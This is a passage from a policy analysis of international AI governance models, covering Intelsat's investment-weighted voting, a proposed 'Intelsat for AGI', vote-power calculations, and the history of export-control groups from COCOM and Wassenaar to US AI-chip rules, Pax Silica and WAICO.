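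A partnership of governments could not count on all the computing time at the five gigafactories either. If states only match the EU's 17%, the public partners will control about a third of it, equivalent to some 170,000 chips. To get the rest, they would have to pay more or rent it from the consortia. The 2027 date also leaves little time to choose sites, install chips and connect power under rules that took effect only in 2026.

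The blueprint argues in reply that a partnership need not match American spending. It cites China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which built models comparable to those of the leading developers while spending less. But it acknowledges that these models performed below the frontier, so they are better evidence that a follower can build models for less money than that it can catch up. Richer rivals can also use the same efficiency gains.

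The claim about talent has a similar weakness. The blueprint finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A French researcher employed in California would count towards the 87. A partnership might try to recruit these researchers, but many already have well-paid jobs at its competitors.

The blueprint acknowledges that the plan also depends on American chips. Euratom's founders similarly relied on the United States as their main source of enriched uranium. A partnership could make its members less dependent on American models, but Washington could still cut off their supply of chips.

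These objections don't refute the blueprint's more modest argument that, even short of the frontier, a partnership would give its members trained staff, useful data and models that no foreign supplier could withdraw. Members could instead use open models, which anyone can download. The blueprint estimates that these are between three and more than six months behind the best closed models, but warns that governments may stop their release as they become more dangerous. If that happened, members would still have a jointly owned model.

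Members would still have to settle the terms. The blueprint proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, so some states would pay for machines in other countries. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions. The blueprint leaves voting rules to the founders but calls for quick decisions without long searches for consensus, which probably means a member could be outvoted on what to train or release.

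They would also need a rule for members that leave. Britain and Euratom could divide fuel and equipment, but a state leaving an AI partnership might take a complete copy of a jointly trained model. The remaining members would have no reliable way to get it back.

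## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for advanced AI: votes by investment

The founders of Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global system of communications satellites, agreed in 1964 to give member countries votes in proportion to their investment. The United States, which was far ahead of the others in technology and expected to use the satellites most, got a majority of the votes, but its partners kept some power over the most important decisions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a similar body to build AI.

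### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, so a worldwide system offered a quick success. The US government also wanted influence in developing countries. The likely alternative, a satellite network owned by the American telephone company AT&T, would have needed costlier ground stations and would probably have served mainly rich countries.

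In 1962 Congress gave the task to a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT's history of its first fifteen years (1978) describes a mandate to set up a global commercial system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable".

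The American government kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The first agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted. It took effect at once for 11 states, including the Vatican, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

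### The 1964 rules: an American majority with limits

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat. Each government either invested directly or named a telephone company or other body to invest. Each investor's share of the ownership and votes equalled its share of the total cost, which was initially estimated at $200 million.

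Negotiators based the shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists these original shares:

| Member | Share of investment and votes (%) |
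|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other states together | 5.7 |

A member with a share of at least 1.5% had its own seat on the governing committee, and smaller members could combine their shares to get one. The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority of votes settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

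Fourteen kinds of decision were harder to pass, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, users' charges, launches and large contracts. The members in favour needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which at first meant 73.5 in total. The United States could veto these decisions because the other members had only 39 votes between them, but it needed partners to pass them. Britain and France together had enough votes to make up the difference, while France and West Germany fell short by 0.3. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed the support of at least one European member.

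Europe could delay many of these decisions but not block them for good. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches needed for the first global system, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. These rules therefore probably mattered mainly because members bargained with them in mind.

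The agreement also protected the American majority from new members. Existing members' shares shrank in proportion as others joined, but the newcomers' original shares could not exceed 17% in total. The United States would therefore keep at least 83% of its original 61%, or about 50.6% of the votes. (Forethought starts from 60.1% and gives a floor of 50.5%, but the agreement's own annex has 61.0%.)

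COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system, hiring other companies to build the satellites. When bids were equally good, it had to try to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their investment. A state could leave on three months' notice, but its investor still had to pay what it owed and contribute to the future cost of existing contracts.

### The 1971 agreements: the United States loses its veto

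The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary and required a conference on a permanent arrangement, which members hoped would take effect by 1970. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms later. The United States accepted a temporary agreement in return for a quick start and control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite.

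The new talks began in February 1969 and ended in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The agreements took effect in February 1973. They based each member's investment share on its recent use of the satellites (Intelsat, 1971). A member whose use fell would invest less and have fewer votes, subject to a small minimum share.

No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new Board of Governors, however much it used the system. Any votes above that limit went to the other governors in equal shares. The Board was to have about 20 governors representing the larger investors, alone or in groups. Up to five more could represent regional groups of at least five small members, whatever their combined investment.

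If the Board failed to agree unanimously, it could pass an important decision with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40% of the votes could block a decision under the first rule, because the others held only 60%, but it could not block one alone under the second. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors to block a decision, and also to pass one under the first rule.

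Intelsat also introduced equal voting. Governments met in an Assembly of Parties and investors in a Meeting of Signatories. Each member had one vote, and both bodies needed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance. The Assembly mostly made recommendations, though it could expel a member that broke the rules. The Board kept control of budgets, contracts and satellites.

The rules for amending the operating agreement, which covered members' finances, took into account both the number of investors and the size of their investments. After the Meeting of Signatories approved an amendment, either two-thirds of the investors, holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the investors, regardless of their holdings, had to accept it. The amendment then bound every member that stayed. Members had therefore pooled sovereignty, since large and small investors alike could be bound by changes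 they opposed.

Leaving remained easy. A state still had to give three months' notice, and it lost its votes as soon as it did. Intelsat then repaid the value of the state's share over time, minus what the state owed. Dividing a satellite system was simpler than dividing Euratom's property in Britain, because members owned shares of a business with a calculable value.

### Competition and privatisation

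Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intersputnik's founding agreement stresses respect for states' sovereignty and independence.

The agreements did little to stop members from competing with Intelsat. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly about whether the system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but the Assembly could only make recommendations. Members' dependence on American rockets was a stronger restraint, and in 1965 Washington banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States. That restraint weakened in the 1970s, when France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket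 in 1974 and Europe had its own launcher by 1979.

Intelsat began to face competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to charge all customers the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's original reason for supporting the system. With rich countries no longer willing to back it, Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

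Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project to build an important commercial technology. Intelsat shows that a country far ahead of its partners may choose to share control, and that the project can then work quickly. It is weaker evidence that other countries could persuade a reluctant leading country to share, because the United States had committed to an international system before consulting its partners.

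### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Governments would jointly own the project and pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

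The project would have nine founders. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the proposal describes as essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to join. China, the EU, Taiwan (as "Chinese Taipei") and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later.

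The proposal divides ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, but companies would have neither seats nor votes. Votes would be proportional to equity. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Two-thirds of the vote would be needed for major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what constraints shape its values, when to deploy a model and whether to release the file that contains it.

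Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not learning to automate much of AI research. The project could change its threshold as algorithms improved.

Outsiders would face much more pressure than under Intelsat, which sold its services to non-members. An outsider would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to exceed the training limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would then receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. An outsider not in good standing would be cut off from all AI-related trade. The plan lists buying frontier chips as a benefit of membership, so even outsiders in good standing might not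 get them. This is harsher than Belfield's plan, which would let any compliant country buy chips.

The main argument for such a project is that a monopoly could slow down when necessary. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a developer without close rivals could pause for a few months to deal with the dangers. The project is also meant to stop any single country from controlling an AI far more capable than people. Democratic partners would each fear being overpowered, so they should insist on checks.

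The author writes that some of the note's specifics are almost certainly wrong and that the plan is unfair to most of the world's population. The author also worries that the project could be slow and badly run, or could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote, the author reports having become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

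One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that a project shared among several countries might find it hard, if not impossible, to keep its technology from spreading. The 2026 proposal would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, two-thirds of whom would be needed to unlock it. That would protect a stored model, but the project would also have to protect the model while it is running and the knowledge of hundreds of engineers.

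### Who could pass a major decision?

The draft treaty in the appendix does not specify whether a major decision needs two-thirds of all equity or only two-thirds of the equity that carries votes. The difference could be large. The treaty gives companies no votes, and it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members in good standing probably cannot vote either.

Suppose no one else has bought in yet and the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally. If the rule means two-thirds of all equity, the nine founders' combined 67% is barely enough. If one of the smaller founders refuses, the others have only 65.1% and the decision fails, so each of the nine has a veto.

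If only voting equity counts, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or about 78%, and can take every major decision alone. Other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale to bring the US share below two-thirds.

Under the summary of the proposal, two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would also have to agree, so the United States would need five partners however the equity was counted. The draft treaty omits this condition. It is probably the most important detail for a negotiator to restore, because without it the smaller founders could have anything from a veto to no formal power.

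### Counting votes by compute

A compute treaty could also give each member votes in proportion to its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Using the rounded Paris Peace Forum shares given earlier, the United States would have 75 of 100 votes, China 15, the EU 5, and all other countries, as one bloc, the remaining 5. This is only an illustration, since Forethought's proposal would allocate votes by investment, and neither China nor the EU would be a founder.

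The Banzhaf index measures how much power each member gets from its votes. In any combination of members that could pass a decision, a member is decisive if the others would fall below the quota without it. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

With a quota of 80, a decision passes if the United States and at least one other member support it, which gives seven possible combinations. The United States is decisive in all seven. China, the EU and the bloc are each decisive only when paired with the United States alone, because a larger combination would still reach the quota without any one of them. Of the ten decisive positions, the United States has seven and the others have one each. China therefore has no more power than the EU, despite having three times as many votes.

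The table gives the results for other rules. The last two rows assume that each of the four members counts once, whatever its compute.

| Rule | United States | China | EU | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota from 51 to 75 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quota of 80 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Quota of 85 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Quota of 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Quota of 95 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
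| One vote each, three of four needed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Three of four members, holding more than half of the compute | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a quota of 85, the United States can pass a decision with China alone, or with the EU and the bloc together. At 90, the United States and China each hold a veto, and the EU and the bloc never affect the result because the two largest members have exactly enough votes together. A higher quota does not always help small members. The EU and the bloc lose all their power when the quota rises from 85 to 90, then regain some at 95, where the United States and China need one of them.

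Negotiators should therefore care at least as much about the quota as about the shares. Raising it from 75 to 80 takes away the United States' power to act alone without changing anyone's votes. The index is limited, though, because it treats every combination as equally likely, while in reality some governments nearly always vote together and others rarely do.

Equal voting, which the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai uses, would remove the American veto. China, the EU and the bloc could together pass a decision while holding only a quarter of the compute. If every country voted separately, the 164 UN members outside the United States, China and the EU would have about 85% of the votes but only 5% of the compute. They could vote for a strict limit on training but could do little to enforce it on the countries that owned the chips.

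A double majority of members and shares, as in the table's last row and Intelsat's rule for amendments, is a compromise. The United States keeps its veto, because no majority of the compute is possible without it. But it must persuade two of the other three members, none of which has a veto. If every country had its own vote, the United States would need the support of many more.

### Would the United States join anything else?

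The obvious objection to an Intelsat for AGI is that it would make American dominance permanent and give it international approval. The author acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". Other countries would give up their largest training runs in return for too few votes to win most decisions.

The argument for giving the United States a larger share is that it would probably reject an equal one, and would then dominate AI alone or through its companies. Other countries would then have no votes at all, so a minority stake would leave them better off. The plan also offers the United States money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. If those are not enough, the other founders could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival.

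History partly supports the reply. In 1964 the United States avoided the UN because it did not want equal votes, but by 1971 it had accepted a 40% limit on its share of the votes and given up its veto. It has also joined bodies that can outvote it, such as the IAEA, where it has one of the Board's 35 votes. These cases are not fully comparable, because by 1971 the United States already had the satellite system it wanted, and the IAEA's Board mostly judges other countries. But they show that the United States has not always insisted on a majority of the votes as a condition of membership.

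The allies may also be in a stronger position than Europe was in 1964. As Forethought points out, the United States did not depend on its allies for satellite technology then, but it now relies on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips themselves. The other founders might therefore negotiate a US share below 52%, though the talks could take longer. Their position would be stronger still if Taiwan, which the proposal leaves out, joined them.

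Waiting for better terms is riskier with AI than it was with satellites. The draft treaty, like Intelsat's first agreement, is temporary, and members would replace it within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's other members could wait because they expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI greatly increased the American lead instead, the United States would have little reason to give up control.

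Other members would also need a way to enforce their votes. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, which could seize them once the project had produced AGI. To prevent this, the proposal would give each founder's leaders a switch to shut down the data centres. According to a footnote, the United States might not accept that, so each founder could instead own some of the chips and destroy them if others broke the agreement. If the United States refused both, the other members would have to trust it to respect the votes, even under a good voting rule.

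The reply makes a good case for an American veto, since the United States is unlikely to let others decide how it uses most of the world's compute. The case for letting it decide most questions alone is weaker. A quota slightly above its share of the votes, or a double majority, would protect it from being outvoted and still require it to find partners. Forethought prefers a simple majority for most decisions partly because it is faster, but Intelsat covered the world in five years under rules that required American officials to find partners for the most important decisions.

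## Supplier groups: COCOM, Wassenaar and the chip export controls

Intelsat needed a treaty because its members were going to own satellites together. States that only want to keep a technology out of other hands do not need one, because each government can already require its companies to get a licence before they export listed goods. The few states that make the technology therefore need only agree on which goods to list and which buyers to refuse, and the buyers have no say.

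Western governments have coordinated export controls since 1949, mostly for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. COCOM, their Cold War committee, gave each member a veto over the others' most sensitive sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed it, lets the exporter's own government decide on every sale. Since 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have also matched their controls on chip-making equipment without setting up a common body.

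### COCOM: a common list and a veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) met in Paris to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. By 1990 it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A CIA paper from the 1980s explains that members made all decisions unanimously and that the decisions did not bind them under international law.

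The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a review of American export controls, describes how COCOM worked. Members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, and on the countries to which they would restrict sales. Each government applied the lists through its own law. A government could approve its companies' sales of less sensitive industrial goods to restricted countries on its own, but it had to submit sales of the most sensitive ones to the committee, where any member could block them.

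This worked well while members wanted the same thing. In 1985, for example, the United States proposed easier rules for sales to China, and the others accepted. But the CIA paper warned that when members' trade and security interests diverged, any one of them could hold up the committee.

COCOM also relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. COCOM had no inspectors and could not impose penalties, so the US Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies responsible. COCOM's members then agreed on a common standard for licensing and enforcement, which all of them were to meet by April 1991.

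Countries outside COCOM could undercut its controls if they made similar goods. COCOM as a whole neither rewarded them for cooperating nor seriously penalized them for refusing. The United States offered cooperating countries easier access to its own exports, and by 1990 Switzerland and Finland had most of the available benefits. The United States also required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling certain goods. No other member did this, and some were uncomfortable asking outsiders to accept US rules that applied so far outside US territory.

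### Wassenaar: a common list and national decisions

COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed in March 1994. By then Western governments wanted to give Russia better access to the world market in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In December 1995 they agreed with Russia and other states on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town. It started work in 1996 and now has 42 members.

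Wassenaar's members adopt common lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus. Each then writes the lists into its own law and decides alone whether to license a sale. No member can veto another's export, and the arrangement has no agreed list of countries to restrict. Members share some information. If one government refuses to license certain sensitive goods and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second must tell the others after it grants the licence, normally within 60 days.

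The consensus rule gives Russia a veto over the lists. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has used its membership to block new items, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Additions were often slow even without a Russian veto. According to an analysis described in the trade journal WorldECR (2024), the other members cannot easily expel Russia because it would not vote for its own removal.

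Like-minded governments have worked around the veto by placing national controls on the blocked items. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on 24 technologies, including some used in quantum computing and chipmaking. It waived its licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts 11 countries that had already introduced or announced similar rules: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. In 2025 the European Commission expanded the EU's control list to include items that Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

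Russia could therefore keep items off the common list, but it could not stop other members from adopting the same controls nationally. SIPRI points out that Wassenaar still helped, because members had discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors there before adopting them. A drawback of this approach is that many countries outside Wassenaar model their controls on its lists, so they will not pick up items that were never added.

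### Matching controls on chip-making equipment

Chip factories depend on machines from a handful of companies. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It shares the market for older lithography machines with Nikon and Canon of Japan. American companies and Japan's Tokyo Electron make much of the other equipment.

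In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. ASML and Tokyo Electron could have taken some of the business that American companies lost, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports too. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. The Dutch had kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Neither country's rules named China as the target. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* suggests that Wassenaar would probably have been the forum for such controls if it had been working well.

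Each government licenses its own companies' sales, as in Wassenaar, but the United States also claims authority over foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. In October 2023 it used this claim to restrict sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Netherlands brought the same models under its own licensing, so the Dutch government again decided whether to license the sales, but they remained restricted.

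| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement | Equipment controls since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 allied states in 1990 | 42 states, including Russia but not China | United States, Netherlands and Japan |
| What they agree on | Lists of goods and of restricted countries | Lists of goods | Broadly similar national controls |
| Who decides on a sale | The exporter's government, and every other member for the most sensitive goods | The exporter's government | The exporter's government, and sometimes the United States as well |
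| Outsiders | American trade benefits if they adopt similar controls | May copy the lists | May need a US licence for goods with American technology |
| Leaving | A member stops taking part | A member stops taking part | A government repeals its own rule |

### The tier rule of January 2025

The United States went much further with chips, and acted alone. A week before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to every country. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), officials feared that Chinese companies were renting chips through cloud services, or buying them through shell companies in countries that could still import them. They also found negotiating country by country too slow. The Emirati company G42 had spent months in talks, and had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms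 and remove its Huawei equipment before it could buy from Nvidia.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed almost entirely cut off. Every other country had an import limit for 2025 to 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington. Companies that met American security and human rights conditions could import more without using up their country's allowance.

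American cloud companies could have got general permission to build data centres abroad, but only within limits on the share of their chips they placed there. A company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put at most 250,000 outside the top tier, and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country.

The middle tier included India and about twenty NATO members, among them Poland and Turkey. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to a policy that would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and companies argued that it would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. The administration replied that China could not yet meet its own demand for AI chips,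 let alone export many.

Neither side could test its prediction, because President Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department announced this in a press release, and the text remained in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. The department formally repealed it only in November 2026.

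### Selling to China and closing the cloud

Trump also loosened the ban on China itself. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. A seller may ship at most half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government takes 25% of the revenue.

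Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and received approval for nearly 880,000. The screening may have been weaker than the low approval rate implies. A New York Times investigation, described in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, found no sign of activity at the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix.

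Beijing then held back many of the chips that Washington had approved. It admitted the first H200s in August but required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowances outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by November about 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why.

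Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this too. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it would give companies headquartered in China, Russia or some twenty other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because US officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

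China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in its trade with other countries and breaking understandings between the two governments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have probably left China with much less computing capacity than its companies would otherwise have bought. Those companies asked for about four times as many chips as the United States approved, and they own only a small share of the world's AI compute. But nobody knows how much China would have had without the controls, since American companies have also spent more.

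Smuggling makes the effect harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of the compute in China was smuggled suggests a larger problem, though it covers chips accumulated over several years. The ranges are wide because analysts rely on court cases, press reports and gaps in sales data. No supplier group has inspectors to count chips after delivery, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material.

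Smuggling estimates also miss the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned B300 chips, from one of Nvidia's newest series, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

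China's production of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Washington approved more American chips than that for China, and each Huawei chip is much slower than Nvidia's latest. By August 2026, though, James judged that domestic chips were so well established in the Chinese market that the H200 had arrived too late.

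The equipment controls seem harder to escape. China's most advanced factories have no commercial EUV machines, so they use older ones that need more steps to print the same pattern and produce more defective chips. Still, in late 2023 Huawei was selling phones with an advanced processor made this way. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Chinese factories also had time to stock up on equipment before each new restriction, and China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024.

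### Speed, and who pays for it

Supplier groups can act much faster than treaty bodies because no parliament has to ratify anything and the target does not have to agree. Japan and the Netherlands had new rules in force within eight months of their understanding with Washington, while the Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. American law also lets the Commerce Department impose export controls without first asking for public comment.

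This speed is especially useful where a few companies control a step that everyone else needs, as they do in chipmaking. Three governments were therefore enough to restrict most advanced chip-making equipment, whereas a limit on AI training would need the consent of the states doing the training. Wolf (2023), who formerly ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told the US Senate in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* that controls by small groups of allies would be more effective and do less harm than unilateral ones.

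One government acting alone can impose or drop an export control overnight, so an ally that gives up sales to support a common policy cannot be sure that the policy will last. A Malaysian data centre company faced a national import limit in January 2025, no limit that May and a licence requirement in November 2026, and Malaysia's government had no vote on any of these changes. The United States has also bargained over controls in trade talks with China, according to SIPRI. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, during a trade truce, it suspended the change for a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

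Allies are also harmed by choices they did not make. ASML and Tokyo Electron lose Chinese customers whenever Washington persuades their governments to tighten the rules. China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, three days after the Dutch published their 2023 rules. Its later controls on critical minerals have disrupted production well beyond the United States. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press partners to apply American equipment restrictions to their own exports. Under COCOM, the Netherlands could have blocked an addition to the common list. Today it can refuse to match an American control, but Washington may then restrict the Dutch machines anyway because they contain American parts.

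Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to build substitutes. China was subsidising its chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors, and he was probably right about the direction of the effect. His remedy of resuming sales looks weaker after 2026, because when the United States allowed sales again, Beijing held many of the chips at the border to protect its own suppliers. Once a government has decided that it cannot rely on foreign chips, an offer to resume sales may not change its mind. Unlike controls on chips, controls on chipmaking equipment at least slow the development of substitutes.

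Supplier groups also place no limits on how their members use the technology at home. The United States can deny China a chip while letting an American company use the same chip to train any model it likes. Belfield's proposal to sell chips only to states that regulate AI would change this, but the members would first have to agree on a safety standard for themselves, which COCOM, Wassenaar and the equipment controls never required.

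## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Members of COCOM and its successors coordinated what they would refuse to sell. The United States has also been recruiting countries to mine, manufacture and invest together under a declaration called Pax Silica, which the first countries signed in December 2025. China has recruited a different group for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai that any state may join. WAICO's first members signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

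Pax Silica promotes investment in the minerals, factories and data centres that AI needs, while WAICO plans training, technical standards and joint projects, mainly for developing countries. Neither body regulates compute, so a government can join one or, like Kazakhstan, both without accepting any limit on the models its companies train.

### Pax Silica: 25 signatures on a declaration

American officials launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed the declaration that day. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026.

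| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February to May | India, Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| 23 June | Germany, Greece | 16 |
| 26 June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 24 |
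| 31 July | Italy | 25 |

The total leaves out the European Union, which signed on 23 June, and the Netherlands, which takes part without having signed. Italy still seemed to be the latest signatory in November. Taiwan attended the first summit but has not signed either. The Netherlands and Taiwan are home to ASML and TSMC, probably the two hardest companies to replace in chipmaking. Their absence from the formal group matters less because Washington also deals with both governments directly.

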